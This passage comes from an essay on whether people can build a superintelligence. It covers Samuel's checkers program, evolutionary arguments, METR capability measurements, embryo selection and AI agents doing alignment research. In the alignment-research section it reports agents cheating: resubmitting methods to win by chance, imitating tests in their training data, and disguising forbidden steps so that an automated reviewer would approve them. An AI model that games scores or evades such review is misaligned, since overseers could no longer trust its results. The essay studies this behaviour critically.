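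Real problems fall somewhere in between. Ashby thought that most natural and social problems have helpful structure, because small changes usually have small effects and many systems divide into parts that hardly influence one another. If a system has a thousand components with a hundred options each, trying every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, but if each component can be settled separately, it takes 100,000, or a little over a day at one per second. He admitted that nobody had yet adequately explored how far social and economic systems divide like this. He thought chess was unusually awkward because moving a rook one square can change everything.

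Even when the search works perfectly, it finds whatever the score measures. If the designer's meter reads ten of the switches backwards, the process will set those ten wrong as reliably as it sets the other ninety right, and the meter will show a perfect score.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote it.

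The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and worked back to the best move, assuming its opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve, but he did not specify how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The program learned this by comparing two scores for the same position, one calculated directly from the board and the other by looking ahead and scoring what was likely to follow. When they differed, it adjusted the weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score, which drew on more information. A feature that kept scoring badly went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place.

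In practice games, one copy of the program, Alpha, changed its weights after every move while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed throughout the game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero. Samuel included this drastic step because the search could get stuck at a setting that no small change would improve, as happens with the paired switches.

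The program played very poorly at the start of its first series of 28 practice games. By the end, people described it as a better-than-average player, though it learned erratically. Samuel then made it more cautious about introducing new features and about learning from an opponent's mistakes. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The program developed a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and in one series it had still not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

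Samuel's result refutes the claim that a program cannot exceed its author's skill, but it does not show that the author needs no understanding. He chose the features himself and found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He could not define some of the ideas that experts seemed to use, so he could not put them in. He also had to fix one term himself, the advantage in pieces. With its sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Samuel noted that without the term, the program might have relied on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its two judgements would then have agreed perfectly, and it would have learned nothing about checkers.

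He knew of a more general method, training a randomly connected network such as Rosenblatt's perceptron. He thought it was a long way from practical use because the networks engineers could then build were much smaller than those of animals.

### The argument from evolution

Animal brains are themselves the product of variation and selection, with no designer choosing the features. Chalmers turns this into an argument for AI:

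1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution had no foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do the same thing much faster. Chalmers grants that a critic could resist the argument by saying that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck.

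Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, developed the point about luck into a serious objection. One hypothesis they consider is that a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce it. The other is that workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. Under either hypothesis, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. The fact that people exist therefore does not, by itself, seem to show which hypothesis is correct.

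The strength of the objection depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, every member of that class lives where intelligence evolved, so she learns nothing from finding that she does too. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Since the first hypothesis implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like her, this preference would outweigh almost any evidence for the second. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion about biology from what is nearly armchair reasoning. It is reasonable to share that discomfort and see what remains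 without the Self-Indication Assumption.

Some evidence remains, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever along separate lines. Humans could have existed without any of this, so it is evidence that getting from primitive nervous systems to fairly complex animal minds is not extremely hard. The first neurons could still have been a fluke, and so could the later step from minds like a crow's or an elephant's to a human mind.

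The timing of evolution on Earth is evidence about how many hard steps it involved, especially in the most recent stretch. Suppose evolution had to pass *n* hard steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of finishing them all within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Life on Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and had perhaps another 1.1 billion left. Among planets that produce intelligent life, the proportion that do so as early as Earth did is therefore about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. With seven hard steps this is roughly 21 per cent, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred it is less than one in a billion, which would make Earth's early success extremely surprising. By similar reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence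 that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection does not seriously weaken the evolutionary argument. They are much less hopeful about repeating evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of all animals' nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

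Evolution involved no understanding, yet it produced minds that can do mathematics, so deep understanding is not a precondition for making a mind. This counts against the capacity claim however lucky evolution was. But evolution stopped at human beings, so it provides no example of the further step to superintelligence, and luck still affects how long a blind search would take. People are not searching blindly, because they have brains to study and a vast written record of what minds produce. Current methods draw heavily on that record.

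### How developers train present models

Developers of large language models took the route that Samuel thought impractical. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions, set at random. They show it a passage of text and have it assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the actual next word, so a probability of 0.20 brings a penalty of 1.61 and 0.21 brings 1.56.

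The designer of the hundred switches could learn about only one switch per trial. Training a network is far more efficient, because calculus shows how a tiny change in each number would affect the penalty, for all the numbers at once. The computer moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process on more text, over trillions of words. In very large networks, this search usually doesn't get stuck badly enough to matter, and there is still no complete theory of why. Judging by the paired switches, it should often get stuck, because the numbers are not independent.

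A network trained only to predict human writing will mostly produce work like that of human writers. The next stage, reinforcement learning, does not depend on human examples in the same way. For example, the model might write sixteen programs for the same task, and four might pass an automatic test. Training then makes the reasoning that led to those four more likely. The developers need a test they trust, but they do not need to know how to write the program, just as Ashby's designer only needed to recognize a win.

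The finished model is a very long list of numbers. Its makers can inspect every number, but none has a label, and each takes part in many different calculations. They know the training procedure exactly because they wrote it, but nobody wrote the procedure the model follows when it answers a question about chemistry, and they cannot read it off the numbers. Researchers have traced parts of some models' internal workings, but they are far from being able to explain a whole model as an engineer explains a bridge.

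### Capability in late 2026

The best-known measurements of what these methods have achieved come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have a model attempt them. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put the horizon at about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to measure beyond that.

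In November METR published an update based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

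In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs almost in a straight line. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, but not the later growth, nearly all of which is on the steeper part of the curve.

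A more damaging criticism is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that on real research work the models can manage only far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. These data depend on which jobs staff choose to hand over, but Naam compares horizons at the same success rate, so a difference in success rates doesn't explain the gap. He also offers a good explanation for it. Evaluators who need an automatic pass or fail tend to pick tasks with clear-cut answers, and much of the work in a laboratory has none.

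These results are what one would expect from selection. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution, but is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Training gets past the limits of its makers' understanding most easily on tasks they can score reliably, but a superintelligence would have to surpass people on other tasks too.

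### AI systems doing AI research

Good expected machines to take over the design of better machines, and by late 2026 the leading developers were publishing figures on how far this had gone. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. A person still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Later that month Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure covers work at a level the company labels AL4, which people still supervise.

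Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model that "leads" a quarter of the work may also produce less than a quarter of the progress, because it may lead many routine projects while people lead the few that matter most. A small outside check was less favorable. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the combination of competent engineering and poor research resembles what METR found in November.

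METR carried out a much larger investigation inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but described that estimate as very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress without the help of its models would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

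Its researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing everything else instantly would only halve the total time.

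Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The measure also relies on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the results of unreleased models matter a good deal, because with public models alone a person could still argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in pace. He also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the finding surprised some well-informed people.

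He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubled pace does not show that the process will sustain itself. For that, each improvement in the models must speed up research by a larger factor than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If each doubling makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the second takes nearly 14 months, and progress slows even though AI is speeding up research more than before.

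Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which case is closer to the truth. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of such obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles.

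### Whether builders with machine help are still unenhanced

Tools do not count as enhancement, so a researcher at Anthropic who works with Claude all day is still an unenhanced human. This may look like a verbal trick once the tool leads a quarter of the research, because it seems odd to credit people with work that a machine directs.

Whether people or earlier models get the credit for a new model matters little to the capacity claim. Unenhanced people built the first useful models without help from earlier ones, and if those models help to build better ones, the process still began with unenhanced people. Craftsmen could not cut an accurate screw by hand, but they could make a crude lathe, use it to make a better one, and repeat the process. It would be strange to say that accurate screws were beyond human ability because the last lathe cut them. Restricting the claim to people working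 without AI would make it of little use for predicting what will actually happen, because no leading developer works that way.

A team that built its system by training already has a poor grasp of how it works, and if an AI also chose the training methods, the team may not know why it chose them. Machine help still raises the builders' competence, *c*, relative to the capability requirement, *k*. It raises their competence at making the system safe only if AI systems can also do reliable alignment research, where good results are harder to recognize.

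The strong version of the capacity claim, that no method will work, has lost most of its support. Samuel's program was a counterexample in 1959 to the general principle that makers cannot exceed themselves, so defenders of the claim need a specific reason why selection and training will stop short of superintelligence. The most plausible one is the lack of a good score for judgement, and METR's tests suggest that this is a real weakness in current models. The weakness would have to be permanent to support the claim, and two years of rapid change are a poor basis for predicting whether it will last. No one has yet built a superintelligence, so the claim could still be true.

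The weaker claim, that people cannot design a superintelligence with a reason for every part, is much better supported. The companies closest to building one are not trying to design it that way.

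## Making people more intelligent first

If the builders of a superintelligence are not competent enough, one remedy is to make people more intelligent before anyone builds it. In the capability version of this proposal, people need enhancement to build a superintelligence at all. In the safety version, they need enhancement to build one with acceptable aims.

Someone who fears a botched build has reason to oppose enhancement if the capability version is true and to support it if the safety version is true. Under the capability version, unenhanced people can't build a superintelligence, so they are in no danger from one of their own making. Enhancement would create that danger by raising their competence, *c*, above the capability requirement, *k*. Under the safety version, people can exceed *k* without enhancement, and enhancement is a way to also reach the safety requirement, *s*.

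Hsu comes closest to the capability version when he doubts that AI can be improved systematically without deeper understanding. Training has already improved AI for years without that understanding, so the safety version now deserves more attention.

### The case for smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares make the safety case for enhancing human intelligence first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the alignment problem looks solvable but that people are nowhere near solving it. They think that today's researchers could believe they had a solution without having one, just as alchemists could not tell knowing how to turn lead into gold from merely thinking they knew, so the belief is poor evidence. People usually survive such mistakes with limited damage and learn from them, but Yudkowsky and Soares do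 not expect a second attempt with a superintelligence.

They hope that researchers a step or two more intelligent than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalizing, and would succeed whenever they expected to. They cite Einstein as a partial precedent because he worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They want the enhanced researchers to build a superintelligence with that kind of understanding instead of growing one by training.

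But Einstein also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Isaac Newton, whose ability few would rank below Einstein's, left about a million words of notes on alchemy. Great intelligence evidently didn't protect either man from confidence in a bad idea. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people who surpass Einstein, but nobody has ever observed the kind of person their plan requires. They admit that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work and that they are not experts in the biotechnology. They recommend it as one of several options that deserve more investment.

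### What embryo selection can add

Embryo selection is the enhancement method closest to practical use. During in vitro fertilization, a clinic creates several embryos from the same parents and reads the DNA of one or a few cells from each. A computer then adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, a prediction of some trait. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

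The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = (expected maximum of *n* draws) × (spread of predicted scores among the embryos).

The draws come from a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The larger of two draws averages 0.56, the largest of ten averages 1.54, and the largest of a hundred averages only 2.51, because each extra draw is less likely to beat the best so far. The spread is the standard deviation of the predicted scores, in IQ points.

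Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the possible gains from embryo selection in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their paper, they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among sibling embryos, so the best of ten would on average be 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, above the mean. The worst of ten would on average be as far below the mean, or about 23 points below the best.

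The assumed spread of 7.5 IQ points is generous. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, but *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the genetic variance among siblings is only half that of the population. If *r* is the correlation between the score and intelligence, the spread in predicted IQ among siblings is 15 × *r*/√2. To reach 7.5, *r* must be about 0.71, so the score would have to account for half the variation in intelligence. No score has come close to that, in 2014 or since.

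The predictors have improved, though. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that explains 16.4 per cent of the variation in a reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. That is an *r* of about 0.4, the square root of 0.164. However, this result comes from comparing people from different families, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* warns that such comparisons can mislead. A score may pick up variants that are merely common in well-off groups, which doesn't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents. When the score's developers compared 4,642 pairs of siblings, *r* fell to 0.355. This gives a spread of about 3.8 points and a gain of 5.8 from ten embryos, half of what Shulman and Bostrom's assumption gives.

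| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain with a spread of 7.5 | Gain with a spread of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.4 |

The developers argue that the real gain is larger. The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results and hides part of the link between genes and ability. Correcting for this raises *r* among siblings to about 0.45 and the gain to 7.3 points. But *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* puts the upper limit for ten embryos at about 6 points, even with an ideal score of this type. Outsiders cannot fully settle this disagreement because the score is part of a commercial product and its developers have not published the details of how they made it.

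In practice, parents would often gain less. Many have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the best one may fail to implant. The second best of ten lies 1.00 standard deviation above the average, so using it reduces the gain from 5.8 points to 3.8. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry is not mainly European. Among African American children in one large study, its effect was about two-thirds as strong.

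A gain of 6 points would make a selected child roughly three times as likely to have an IQ above 145. If many parents used embryo selection, the world would have more very able people, but it would not produce anyone more intelligent than von Neumann. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

### Larger changes to the genome

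Shulman and Bostrom also described a way to repeat the selection without waiting for children to grow up. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and select again. Five rounds at 5.8 points each would add 29 points in two and a half years, but later rounds would gain less because selection would use up the variation, and the score would become less reliable as the embryos grew less like the people whose data produced it. Laboratories have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but doing so with human cells is still experimental. Shulman and Bostrom thought the method might be less appealing because the children would be less closely related to the couples who raised them.

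Hsu's estimate of the eventual limit is far higher. In Nautilus he wrote that improving every relevant variant at once would raise intelligence by very roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. He gave no calculation there, but coin tosses show how such a number can arise. Suppose 5,000 variants affect intelligence equally, each person has two copies of each, and each copy is equally likely to be the good or the bad form. A genome is then like 10,000 tosses, with an average of 5,000 heads and a standard deviation of 50. A genome with all heads has 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations.

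The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. The body would also have to support such a brain. A commenter on *The biological intelligence explosion*, a post about enhanced people who enhance one another further, calculated that a brain using ten times the normal energy would need about twice as much blood as the whole body normally gets. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ scores rank people against one another and nobody could rank that high.

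Gene editing would change variants directly. *Embryo Editing* notes that parents could edit a single embryo, whereas selection needs many, and that they would lose much less if an implantation failed. But in the coin model, if genes account for half the variation in intelligence, changing one copy would add only about a fifth of an IQ point, so a gain of 15 points would take some 70 correct edits. Real variants differ in the size of their effects, so the best edits would add more, but geneticists often know only which stretch of DNA is associated with higher scores, not which letter in it makes the difference. Each edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere. *SRG 4*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions a form of editing called spell-checking, in which a laboratory would remove the harmful mutations that every genome carries. If Grace is right about the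 importance of such mutations, they could be a promising target.

Doctors already edit genes in patients, for example in the blood cells of people with sickle-cell disease, but the patients' children do not inherit the changes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. British law forbids clinics to implant an edited embryo, and since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve one. Selecting among embryos is legally much easier than editing them. American companies sell polygenic scores for embryos, while British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

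Brain implants let some paralysed people type or move a cursor by trying to move. American and European regulators treat them as medical devices for patients and have not approved one to make healthy people more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that an implant would have trouble doing so, because a screen already delivers information about as fast as the brain can take it in. To do better than reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how the brain stores these. *SRG 4*, which summarizes Bostrom's similar view, adds that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so no standard format exists for copying them from one brain to another.

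### Whether there is time

A child whose parents select an embryo in late 2026 will be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate at 27, in 2054. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gave a median date of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that such a system arrives before 2100. Both dates come before the child would finish the doctorate, although either forecast could be badly wrong and general AI is not yet superintelligence.

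Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. *The biological intelligence explosion* suggests that doctors may be able to alter dozens or hundreds of genes in adults within a couple of decades. They would first have to deliver the changes to enough brain cells and stop the immune system from attacking the viruses that carry them. Even then, variants that act mainly while the brain is growing would do little for an adult.

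Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point about timing. They say enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and could not win a race against companies that ignore it, so governments would have to halt the development of advanced AI first. Their proposal is therefore to stop for perhaps half a century and use part of that time to produce better researchers. Unenhanced researchers would work on alignment throughout that time, so the benefit of enhancement is only what it adds to their progress. Someone who thinks unenhanced researchers would probably succeed in fifty years has a good reason to support the halt but much less reason to support enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that support, since they say people can cooperate on a halt while disagreeing about enhancement.

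### Whether enhancement would help safety more than capability

More intelligent people would also be better at building AI, so enhancement could bring a dangerous superintelligence sooner. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book, includes arguments for and against slowing enhancement. Enhancement is a step on one path to superintelligence, but it would also prepare people to solve the problem of controlling one.

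Bostrom thought that making people more intelligent would probably help them more with controlling an AI than with making it more capable. Builders can improve an AI's capabilities by trial and error, so patience and experience can substitute for brilliance. Solving the control problem requires foresight, because people must do it before they have seen a superintelligence misbehave.

Making people more intelligent first could allow safety research to finish before a superintelligence is built. Suppose, for example, that unenhanced people need 20 years to build a superintelligence and 30 to learn how to make one safe. Suppose also that capability researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, while safety researchers spend all of theirs thinking. If enhanced people think three times as fast, building a superintelligence takes about 13 years (10 waiting for experiments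 and 10/3 thinking), and learning how to make one safe takes 10. The safety work then finishes about three years before the superintelligence is built, rather than ten years after.

But if safety researchers also spend half their time waiting for experiments, their work takes 15 + 5 = 20 years and still finishes nearly seven years late. So the argument depends on how much safety research relies on experiments. If MIRI is right that testing is not enough, thinking matters most and Bostrom's argument is strong. But much current safety research is training a model, measuring how it behaves and trying again, and enhancement would give that work no special advantage.

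The argument also depends on enhanced people choosing to work on safety. They could instead take better-paid jobs at AI companies, and one commenter on *SRG 4* remarked that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. A commenter on *The biological intelligence explosion* expected that someone with only moderate enhancement would decide that building an AI was easier than enhancing biology further. Enhancement research could also speed up AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to learn how the brain stores beliefs, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before the biologists had finished.

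Enhanced people might also have bad aims. Vinge feared a sinister elite, and *The biological intelligence explosion* notes that societies have elaborate political systems because people don't simply trust their neighbours to share their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would still have human brains and emotions, and they think the smartest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in an institution with good incentives. That is sensible, but nobody has a reliable test for altruism, and a person who wanted power would have a strong motive to look altruistic. Parents who select an embryo cannot know what kind of adult they will raise. The comparison with AI still favours people, because a person with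 ordinary vices and an IQ of 170 is a much more familiar danger than a machine whose aims nobody understands.

### Letting AI systems do the alignment research

AI companies hope to get the extra intelligence from machines. *Could we automate AI alignment research?* describes OpenAI's version of the plan. When ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI aligned its models mainly by having people judge their answers and training the models to give answers people liked. This probably won't work for a superintelligence, because people will not understand its answers well enough to judge them. OpenAI therefore wanted AI systems to help people judge answers, and eventually to do alignment research themselves.

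Unlike the enhancement plan, this one has already produced experimental results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

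The score combined three to five public tests for each failure. For each test, the evaluator measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes a root. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scores 0, where an ordinary average would give 27 per cent, so the agents had to improve on every test. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, and it hid one more test for each failure from the agents.

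For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150.

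The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it owed something to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

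Another experiment is closer to the situation people would face with a superintelligence, because a slightly weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

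Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden step so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of the cheats became a reported method. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

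Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails on harder problems. They think an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be smart enough to be dangerous. They also think people could not train it specifically for alignment research, because people have no supply of correct answers to train it on and "no way of checking" whether a proposal is safe. Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit. They chose failures that public tests already measure, and they cite a paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and others, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that automated research can be dangerous when flawed human judgment lets its errors pass. An agent cannot improve its score on a failure nobody has discovered. Even a known failure may appear only after days of work, so each trial would take days instead of the half hour it took in their study. Chen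 and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

The experiment is still evidence that AI systems can contribute to alignment. Much alignment work is less deep than the problem Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and agents that do it cheaply leave people more time for the rest. People can also test a proposed method on models too weak to be dangerous, but they cannot be sure that it will still work on a superintelligence. Moving to a model 4.7 times as large is a small step in that direction.

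If ordinary people cannot tell whether an AI's alignment proposal is sound, they will have the same trouble with a proposal from enhanced researchers far more intelligent than they are. Governments and companies would have to trust the researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to do so because they expect these researchers to mean well and to know when they are wrong. If an AI could earn the same trust, its proposals would be as good a basis for action, but it would already have to be well aligned to earn that trust. Good's docile machine presents the same difficulty.

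## How human mistakes enter an AI system

People still have to apply a good alignment method correctly, whoever discovers it. They choose what to reward, write code, prepare tests and decide when a model is ready, and an ordinary error at any step can spoil a method that is sound in theory. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several such errors, most of them in 2025 and 2026.

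### Slips and wrong beliefs

Psychologists who study error distinguish slips, in which people do something they did not intend, from errors in which people do what they intended but act on a false belief. A nurse who means to enter 5 milligrams of a drug and types 50 has made a slip, while one who types 50 because she thinks that is the right dose has made the second kind of error. The difference affects who can find the error. The first nurse will often notice it on a second look, because the number on the screen isn't the one she had in mind, but the second can check repeatedly and see nothing wrong.

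Both kinds can occur at every stage of a build. The hospital that trains a scheduling system could go wrong in all these ways:

| Stage | A slip | A wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | The written brief omits urgent cases | A short waiting list means that patients are getting treatment |
| Writing the reward code | A minus sign reverses the score | Cancelled appointments are too rare to matter |
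| Preparing training tasks | Some practice cases contain the answer | Practice on ordinary weeks is enough preparation for an epidemic |
| Configuring tests | The test copy has access to the real booking system | The simulated hospital is realistic enough |
| Reading the results | An analyst opens the previous version's figures | Staff who like the system would notice missing patients |
| Deciding to release | The wrong version goes live | Good averages outweigh a nurse's doubts |

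An error can also change in kind as it passes from one person to another. An engineer who forgets to disconnect the test copy makes a slip. The colleague who then runs the tests does what she intends to do, but she falsely believes that the tests can't affect any real system.

### The objective and the reward

A project at OpenAI provides an early example of each kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes how they trained language models on human judgements. In one experiment, they wanted a model to write good summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. They paid people to pick the best of several summaries, trained a second model to predict those choices, and used its predictions as the first model's reward.

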